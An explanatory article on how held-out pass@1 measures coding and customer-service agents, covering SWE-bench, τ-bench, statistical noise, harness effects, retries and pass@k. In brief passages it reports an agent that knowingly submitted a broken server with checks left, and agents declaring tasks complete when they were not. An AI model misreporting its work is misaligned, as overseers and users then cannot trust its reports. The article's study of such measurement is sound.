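# Held-out pass@1 as a measure of what coding and task agents can do

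## What are pass@1 and a hidden verifier?

Pass@1 measures how often an AI system completes a task when it gets a single attempt. Researchers and AI companies use it mostly for coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit a program over many steps. They also use it for agents that do other work on a computer, such as processing a customer's refund. An evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks and submits its one attempt at each to a verifier, which accepts or rejects it. The verifier is usually a suite of automated tests, but is sometimes a database check, another model or a person. A score of 60% means the verifier accepted six attempts in ten. A verifier is hidden if the agent can neither see nor influence it. Pass@1 is "held out" if the verifier is hidden, is independent of the agent and gave it no feedback.

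### From matching text to running tests

In the 2010s researchers mostly scored generated code the way they scored machine translation, by comparing it with a reference text. Some required an exact match. Others used BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that the two texts share. Neither method suits code well, because very different texts can do the same job. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which behave identically when `b` is a true-or-false value, though an exact-match score would count one of them as wrong. BLEU can also make the opposite error, which is at least as bad, and give a broken program a high score, because changing one character can break a program while leaving its text almost the same.

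Kulal and colleagues therefore ran the code. They collected 18,356 short C++ programs that people had submitted for 677 programming-contest problems, and paid workers to describe each line in ordinary language. Their system had to turn the descriptions back into a working program. It received some public test cases, each an input with its expected output, and could try candidate programs on them up to a fixed number of times. It then had to submit one final program, which the researchers ran on both the public cases and hidden ones. With 100 tries, the best method produced an accepted program 44.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter for the system's first guess.

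*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, made pass@k the standard term. It credits the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who called it "success rate at B", where B is the budget of tries. Kulal and colleagues used those tries on public tests and ran only one program on the hidden tests, whereas Chen and colleagues ran all k programs on the deciding tests and counted the problem as solved if any program passed. With one attempt, the two measures are the same.

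Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem; GPT-3, the general model it descended from, solved none. They also computed BLEU, a text-matching score, for every program Codex wrote. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones, which is strong evidence against grading code by text matching.

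### The definition

Pass@1 is the probability, averaged over a set of tasks, that the verifier accepts one attempt by the agent. If there are N tasks and the agent's chance of success on task i is p_i, then

pass@1 = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

A model's chance of solving a task can be strictly between 0 and 1 because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems with Codex's chance of solving each: 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for unscrambling a string whose letters had been rotated in groups of three. Pass@1 over these three problems is the average, 1.075 / 3, or about 36%, which doesn't describe Codex's chance on any one of them.

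Two related measures use several attempts per task. Pass@k is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of k attempts, averaged over tasks. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that it accepts all k attempts, also averaged over tasks. Both equal pass@1 when k = 1.

### A coding task from start to verdict

HumanEval problems fit on a few lines. Most recent work on coding agents uses larger tasks, modeled on those that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code in repositories. Users of a project file an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature, and a programmer with a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes. Jimenez and colleagues kept pull requests that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved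 an issue, and that also changed the project's tests. They then discarded those that would not install or whose tests gave the same results on the old and new code, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

One of the 500 comes from sympy, a library for algebra. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the function refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives that report and the whole repository as it stood before the repair, but not the human solution or the tests that came with it. It searches and edits the code with whatever tools it has, then submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

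Scoring begins from a clean copy of the old repository, so anything the agent did outside its patch has no effect. The scoring program installs the project, adds the test files from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch doesn't apply, the program tries to fix its formatting, and if that fails, the attempt scores zero.

To succeed, an attempt must pass every test in two groups, and a test that fails to run counts as failed. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human solution is in place, so they check the new behaviour. In the sympy task, the added test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the repair and must still pass after it, so they catch a patch that fixes the crash but breaks something else. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.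 A patch that passes 51 of those 52 tests scores the same as an empty file. Readability and design don't affect the score.

### A task without code

When the task is not to write a program, the verifier can often check the state in which the agent leaves its environment. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent acts as a customer-service worker with access to a shop's order database and written policy. Another language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange request per delivered order. Under the script, she chooses whichever option saves more money and asks how much each would save.

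To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The verifier compares the final database with the expected one and searches the messages for the two numbers. The rest of the conversation doesn't affect the result, so the evaluators don't have to grade it.

### Three meanings of "held out"

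The term "held-out" comes from machine learning, where researchers keep some data out of training so they can test on it. For agents, it has three meanings that people often confuse: the agent cannot see the tests, the model did not train on the tasks, or nobody used the test results to choose or improve the agent. A score can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

Hiding a benchmark's tests from the agent is not enough to make the benchmark held out. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses SWE-bench Verified as its validation set and saves a slower benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for the final test. The agent can't see the Verified tests, but their results guide choices during development, and the tasks are public. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) think it safe to assume that current models have trained on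 the benchmark's repositories and probably on the issues themselves. This is usually called contamination, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as exposure to evaluation material before testing. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But even the best model in that comparison solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes that could have come from memorization.

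A benchmark can use novel tasks without limiting the system to one attempt or hiding the verifier. In SPoC, Kulal and colleagues kept 158 problems entirely out of their training data. If they had counted a success whenever their system found a program that passed the public tests, the problems would still have been new to the model, but the system would have tried its candidates on those tests and kept the one that passed. Their hidden test cases guard against this kind of success.

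Verdicts can go unused even when the tests are exposed and the tasks are public. For example, a team might do all its tuning on the separate development set that Jimenez and colleagues provide, which has 225 tasks from six other repositories, and then run the finished agent once on the main benchmark. No verdict on the main tasks would have shaped the agent, but if the team had left the new test files in the repository by mistake, the agent could still read them.

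Of these properties, the requirement that verdicts go unused is probably the easiest to break without noticing. Jimenez and colleagues ran models with different amounts of code in the prompt and reported each model's best result. Claude 2's was 1.96%, only slightly above the 1.87% from its next-best setting. Chen and colleagues similarly reported the rival model GPT-Neo's best result from three settings for how randomly it chose its words. A maximum over several runs is not quite the score of an agent fixed in advance.

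Studies in which an agent improves a program over many rounds need a stricter setup. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents refined their solutions on 151 examples, and only the experimenters scored the final versions on 107 others. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), the agent similarly sees its score on 200 public examples after each round but never sees 200 private ones.

Held-out pass@1, as defined at the start, requires a hidden, independent verifier and no feedback to the agent. It does not guarantee that the tasks were new to the model, or that the developers did not pick the agent from twenty candidates because it scored well on those tasks, so both must be established separately.

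### The model and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which consists of the tools, prompts, limits and environment around it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. The software that runs the tasks and grades the results is not part of the agent. Anthropic calls it the evaluation harness to distinguish it from the agent's harness.

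The harness can change a model's score substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2, an open coding model, on the 500 Verified tasks ten times with each of two harnesses. The model, tasks and tests were the same, but it averaged 63.5% with their own minimal harness and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, which has more features. OpenAI cites an even wider relative spread for GPT-4 on a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite, from 2.7% with an early harness that retrieved relevant files to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A statement such as "the model scores 63%" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the harness.

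One remedy is to hold the harness constant. The SWE-bench website has a full leaderboard for complete systems and a separate comparison in which every model uses the same bare command line. Even in that comparison, results from versions 1 and 2 of the shared harness are not necessarily comparable, according to the site. The research group Epoch AI reports its own runs on 484 of the 500 tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which notes that the group significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. A jump in its scores across that date could be partly due to the upgrade.

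### Wrong verdicts and self-reports

Most readers want to know the true success rate, the share of attempts that do what the task asked. The score is based instead on the verifier's verdicts, and the verifier can accept an incorrect attempt or reject a correct one.

A false fail is correct work that the verifier rejects. OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user complains that a setting called `copy` has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. An agent that sensibly made the setting work would fail.

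A false pass is wrong or incomplete work that the verifier accepts. Yao and colleagues concede that τ-bench allows false passes. For example, an agent that issues Mei Davis's return without asking her to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database as expected. Brand and Denain point out that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass.

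Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking task from τ-bench's successor, found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the check, although the result was better for the customer. That is a false fail if the task was to help the customer, but not if it was to apply the policy as the airline meant it.

Results can also be self-reported, either by the agent or by the model's developer. Agent-reported success is the share of attempts that the agent itself declares complete. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A developer-reported score is a benchmark score that a model's maker measured and published itself, such as the 33.2% that OpenAI reported for its own GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. That figure came from hidden tests,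 but OpenAI ran them with several publicly available harnesses and used the best harness's result as its headline score.

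## What does a pass@1 score estimate, and how precisely?

Nobody can directly observe the success probabilities p_i that pass@1 averages. An evaluator only sees whether the verifier accepted particular attempts. Suppose the evaluator runs the agent m times on each of N tasks, and records x_ij = 1 if the verifier accepts attempt j at task i and x_ij = 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of pass@1 is the share of all attempts that passed:

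estimate = (sum of all x_ij) / (N × m)

This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the evaluation, the results would average out to the true pass@1. Each x_ij equals 1 with probability p_i, so its expected value is p_i, and the expected value of the overall average is the average of the p_i. This holds for any m, including the one attempt per task that most papers on agents use, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. But a single run can be far from the true value. On the three HumanEval problems described earlier, where Codex's pass@1 is about 36%, a run with one attempt per task can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

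More runs bring the estimate closer to the rate at which the verifier accepts the agent's work, but they don't correct the verifier's mistakes.

### Task noise and run noise

A score can miss for two reasons: the benchmark's tasks may happen to be easier or harder than the work they stand for, and the agent may be lucky or unlucky in its attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. Under that assumption the two errors simply add:

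variance of the estimate = Var(p_i)/N + mean[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(N × m)

Var(p_i)/N is the task noise. It is large when the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, because a different draw of tasks could then give quite a different score. The rest of the variance is run noise. A single attempt at task i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent's chance of success is one half and falls to zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Running each task more times reduces only the run noise, while adding tasks reduces both.

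With one attempt per task, the formula simplifies to P(1 − P)/N, where P is the agent's pass@1. This is because Var(p_i) equals mean[p_i²] − P² and mean[p_i(1 − p_i)] equals P − mean[p_i²], so the unknown mean[p_i²] cancels when the two are added. For a 60% score on 500 tasks, the result is 0.24/500 = 0.00048. The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, each way. A single run that scores 60% is therefore compatible with a pass@1 from about 56% to 64% on tasks of the same kind.

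The ±4.3 points can have very different causes. If an agent always solves 300 of the 500 tasks and never solves the other 200, it scores exactly 60% every time, so all of the uncertainty is task noise and rerunning the agent wastes money. If an agent instead has a 60% chance of solving each task, all of the uncertainty is run noise, and ten runs would cut the interval to ±1.4 points.

Real coding agents seem to be closer to the agent that repeats itself. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 ten times with their minimal harness, and the scores averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points for one run at that score, so run noise makes up roughly a quarter of the variance. An unlimited number of runs would narrow the 95% interval only from ±4.2 to ±3.6 points, or about 14%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports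 a similar figure from 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Repeated runs could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model, and this limit ranged from 2% to 23% across models.

The run noise comes from tasks that the agent solves on some runs but not others. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of an agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen to expose this variation. Of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

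The ±4.3 points also depend on Miller's assumption that tasks are drawn at random, which most benchmarks don't fully meet. SWE-bench took its tasks from only 12 projects. An agent that does well on one project's code probably does well on many of that project's tasks, so 500 tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 once he allowed for questions that share a passage. I know of no reason to expect a factor of three for code, but the interval is probably too narrow for predicting success on a project outside those 12.

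### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested Devstral-2 and two smaller models: Qwen3-32B, a general model, and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding. They ran each model in both R2E-Gym and their own minimal harness, nano-agent, and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. One was the setting the model's developers recommend, and the other was 0, at which the model should always pick the most likely word. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations gave 60,000 attempts.

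The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a researcher who ran it twice could have reported a five-point improvement without changing the agent.

That would have taken bad luck, since the best and worst of ten runs usually differ by more than two randomly chosen runs do. The standard deviations, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points with a median of 1.5, better indicate how much two runs typically differ. If single-run scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time and by more than 3 points about a sixth of the time.

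Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness, and for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Computers round the numbers in a model's calculations, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two tokens (words or pieces of words) are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Its outputs were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged in a minor detail of phrasing. In one run the agent then searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

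A low temperature can also change what the evaluator wanted to measure. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so each success probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which rerunning the questions cannot reduce.

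None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026. A stronger model's runs on the same tasks can be only so noisy, because the variance between runs can't exceed the total variance, P(1 − P)/N. At a score of 95% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can be at most about 1 point, compared with 2.2 points at 60%. But the gaps between leading models on such a benchmark are usually small too, so the models can still be hard to tell apart.

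Newer benchmarks with harder tasks bring scores back towards the middle of the range, but they often have fewer tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven recent models five times each on 100 engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages are not pass rates, because the grader gives partial credit. An ordinary pass@1 score of 65% from one run on 100 tasks would have a 95% interval of about ±9 points.

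Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers tested the result on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Among the runs that followed the task's data rules, scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is more than the 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Unlike pass@1, this score is continuous, but a company that tries two agents once or twice on its own problem faces much the same uncertainty. Results on a benchmark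 of 500 tasks are steadier because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out.

### Comparing two agents

Most people read a score in order to compare it with another one. If A and B have success probabilities a_i and b_i on task i, and each attempts every task m times, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(a_i − b_i)/N + (mean[a_i(1 − a_i)] + mean[b_i(1 − b_i)])/(N × m)

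The task noise now depends on the differences a_i − b_i. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, those tasks lower both scores and have little effect on the difference. This is called a paired comparison, and it only requires keeping each agent's result on each task. If the evaluator has only the two overall scores, or the agents attempted different tasks, the shared difficulty can't cancel.

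Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two models' HumanEval scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant, when both models solve about half of the 164 problems. Without pairing, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

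Averaging helps much more in a paired comparison between similar models than it does with a single agent's score. Most of the uncertainty in a single score is usually task noise, which rerunning doesn't reduce. In the paired comparison, much of the task noise cancels, and most of what remains is run noise. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training methods that started from the same model. With pairing, the standard error from task noise was only about a sixth of the standard error from run noise. The difference between the methods was not detectable in an unpaired analysis. It was 1.7 standard errors with pairing, still short of significance, and 3.5 with pairing and averaging over five successive versions of each model.

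Leaderboards usually have only one pass-or-fail result per task for each system. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a paired test, McNemar's test, to the 30 highest entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all submitted by the end of 2025. The test excludes every task on which two systems got the same result and checks whether the remaining tasks split more unevenly than coin flips would. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them in common, so the tasks on which they differed split evenly, 18 to 18.

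None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 differed significantly. The median gap between neighbours was a single task, while the median number of tasks that only one of the two solved was 61. With 61 such tasks, one system would need to lead by about 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for the difference to be significant. The same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and where the systems were much further apart. When a difference isn't significant, the published verdicts can't show which system is better, but as Liu and colleagues note, that doesn't mean the two are equally good.

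### How many runs are enough?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs to detect a real improvement. If a single-run score has standard deviation σ and the true improvement is Δ, the number of runs is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the runs. The table shows their results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed.

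| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks takes 9,000 attempts, and running them 36 times each takes 36,000. Few academic groups can pay for that many, so many claims of a one-point gain will stay unproven.

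The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed and includes only run noise. That is right for testing whether a change, such as a new prompt, helped on these tasks. A claim that the change would help on other tasks must also allow for the task noise in the difference. Suppose a_i − b_i has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, as it might for two agents with different strengths. Then the task noise alone is 0.3/√500, or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval can't get narrower than ±2.6 points, however many runs there are. Thirty-six runs could establish a one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified and still give little evidence about which agent would lead on a fresh set of 500 tasks. Task noise matters much less when comparing two versions of the same model, as in Wang's experiment.

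Evaluators sometimes calculate error bars incorrectly. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone. The leaderboard for a later version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). That is good practice, but it makes the scores more precise only for those particular tasks. Miller warns against treating five runs on each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. At a score of 65%, this gives an interval of ±4.2 points, when the correct interval could be as wide as ±9.3. The safe method is to average the runs for each task, then compute the standard error across the 100 task averages.

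### Memory, time limits and lost runs

An agent's chance of success on a task, p_i, also depends on the computer it runs on. Coding agents install software and run tests while they work, and these can fail for lack of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, across six settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the benchmark's recommended processor and memory allowance and shut down any attempt that exceeded it, even for a moment. The most generous setting had no cap.

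Scores were 6 points higher with no memory limit than under the strictest one. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, which explains only part of the gain. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended allowance, errors fell to 2.1% but the score did not change significantly, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents succeed in ways the limit had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, so the memory limit affects which model scores higher.

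The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic says that time limits also matter in some configurations, and that its staff have seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It has not measured that variation or rigorously tested models other than its own.

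Repeated runs correct for only some of this. Slow service on a busy afternoon is run noise, which an evaluator can average out by spreading runs over several days. A memory limit is the same in every run, so it shifts the p_i, and a hundred runs would only give a more precise estimate of the shifted value. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold seems about right to me for scores from different organisations, and a little lenient when each score comes from a single run.

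Evaluators must also decide how to handle attempts that crash. Suppose 5.8% of attempts crash and the agent passes 60% of the others. The score is 56.5% if crashes count as failures and 60% if they are dropped. Dropping them is harmless only if the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest, and Anthropic's results under tight memory limits suggest that they often would have failed anyway. But a crash caused by a faulty server isn't evidence about the agent's ability, so the fair response is to run the attempt again.

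Some scores leave out whole tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it would have failed the missing 23, to 71.4%, if it would have passed them all. This uncertainty isn't due to chance, and it adds to the task noise and run noise.

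## Does one attempt measure what an agent can do?

Pass@1 is a suitable measure for users who give an agent a task once and use the result. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants to know whether that fix will work, and gains nothing from knowing that one of five fixes would have worked. Some work doesn't allow a second try. An agent that refunds the wrong customer or deletes the wrong records can't start again from a clean copy.

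Scoring one attempt also stops anyone from picking the best result afterwards. A high pass@k helps users only if they can tell which of the k attempts passed, and they usually can't without the evaluator's hidden tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, rely on pass@k throughout, but say they use it to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to judge its practical usefulness.

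An agent's limits can lie far above its pass@1, which describes typical performance in one harness. The gap matters most when the question is whether a model could do serious harm. Suppose an agent can break into a certain server in 2% of its attempts. A pass@1 of 2% understates the risk, because an attacker can run the agent 100 times and will know when it has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attacker can also write better prompts, build a better harness or pay for longer runs.

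Pass@1 can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. A company that uses an agent for the same kinds of request all day might find that it solves 60% of them. Staff can handle the other 40% themselves if the agent always fails on the same ones, but if any request might fail, someone has to check them all.

### Retries and consistency

Pass@k measures what retries could achieve, and pass^k measures how consistently the agent succeeds. An evaluator can estimate both from the same runs. If the agent attempts each task m times and passes task i on c_i of them, the formulas that Bjarnason and colleagues use are

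pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Both need at least k runs of every task.

There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten. If three of the ten runs on a task passed, 21 of those choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. No choice contains five successes, because only three runs passed, so pass^5 is 0.

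Counting the combinations gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Treating 3 out of 10 as the true probability and calculating 1 − 0.7^5 gives 83.2%, but this method's estimates are too low on average. Pass@k rises steeply when the success probability is small and then flattens out, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it.

Neither measure can be calculated from pass@1 alone. A steady agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest would have a pass@1 of 50%, and so would an erratic agent that has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt. The steady agent's pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 50%, while the erratic agent's pass@5 would be 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%, and its pass^5 only 3.1%. The table compares these hypothetical agents with two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times on SWE-bench Verified.

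| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (imaginary) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic (imaginary) | 3.1% | 50% | 96.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be over 99% and its pass^5 about 10%. The actual figures are much closer together, so Devstral-2 must solve many tasks nearly every time. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five attempts would have mixed results, which is 27% for Devstral-2 and 37% for DeepSWE-preview. The harnesses differ, so these figures don't fairly compare the two models.

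Retries helped most when Devstral-2 ran in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where its score rose 24.9 points, from 35.4% pass@1 to about 60% pass@5. That is below the 63.8% it reached in nano-agent with a single attempt, so an evaluator who adds retries to a poor harness may still underestimate a model.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. This is sensible when repeated runs already exist, as they should for any claim about a small improvement. They call pass@k an optimistic bound, but it allows only for luck across attempts, not for better tools or prompts.

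### What counts as one attempt?

An attempt begins when a coding agent receives the task and ends with its single submission. In between, the agent can write a program, run it, find a mistake and rewrite it many times, but it may not receive any verdict from the hidden verifier.

Under this rule, the agent can run any tests that it wrote or that came with the task. Programmers work this way too, and the hidden tests still determine whether the result is right.

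Some systems generate several solutions internally, then use a selector, such as another model or a set of visible tests, to choose which one to submit. This also counts as one attempt, because the user receives one answer and the hidden verifier checks only that answer. But the score then reflects the whole system, including the selector and the compute used on discarded solutions. With DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, for example, choosing at random among five patches would give the pass@1 of 34.4%, and a perfect selector would give the pass@5 of 52.9%. A published score of 45% could come from a better model or from the same model with a decent selector, and readers can't tell which unless the developer discloses it.

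Even a little information from the hidden tests breaks the rule. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such information in *BACKENDFORGE*. In each of the 56 tasks, an agent builds the server side of an application, such as a shop or a booking system, from a written specification and a formal list of the requests the server must handle. The hidden tests send requests to the finished server and compare its replies with the specification, and the server must pass every test for the task. In the main experiment, the agent could test its own work against the specification but learned nothing from the hidden tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available model, solved 2 of the 56 tasks.

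Guo and colleagues then gave the same model a tool that ran the hidden tests on its current version of the server. The tool returned only "pass" or "fail" and, after a failure, whether it occurred while building, starting or testing the server. The agent never saw a test, an error message or an expected reply. It solved 7 tasks, the original two and five more. That would have placed it third among the models in the main results, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 3 without the tool.

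The five extra tasks could be due to chance. If the signals had no effect, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would still occur about one time in 16. But one would still expect the signals to help, because an agent that can ask whether it has finished knows when to keep working, and each "fail" gives it another try. Its score is then closer to pass@k than to pass@1, except that each try builds on the last. The signals didn't lead to success on every task. On one, the agent received nine "fail" signals, wrote that it had done everything it could think of, and submitted a server it knew was broken, although it had checks left.

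An attempt also has a length limit, and retries can't always make up for a tight one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director. The agent must search for the film to learn who directed it before it can search for the director. If it is allowed one search per attempt and doesn't already know the answer, starting again won't help. They therefore propose pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction. Every pass@1 score is measured under some T, though many reports don't state it.

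### Does training raise pass@1 without widening what a model can solve?

Zhai and colleagues point out that a rise in pass@1 from 30% to 60% could mean either that the model learned to solve new problems or that it became more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers have argued about which of these happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models for mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic verifier checks the answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. In effect, this method trains the model to raise its pass@1 on the training problems.

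Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared on three benchmarks of short programming problems. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256 for all six training methods the researchers used.

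They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model loses some others. The original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The trained model's answers also looked like ones the original was likely to write, though that comparison used only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did widen the set of problems the model could solve.

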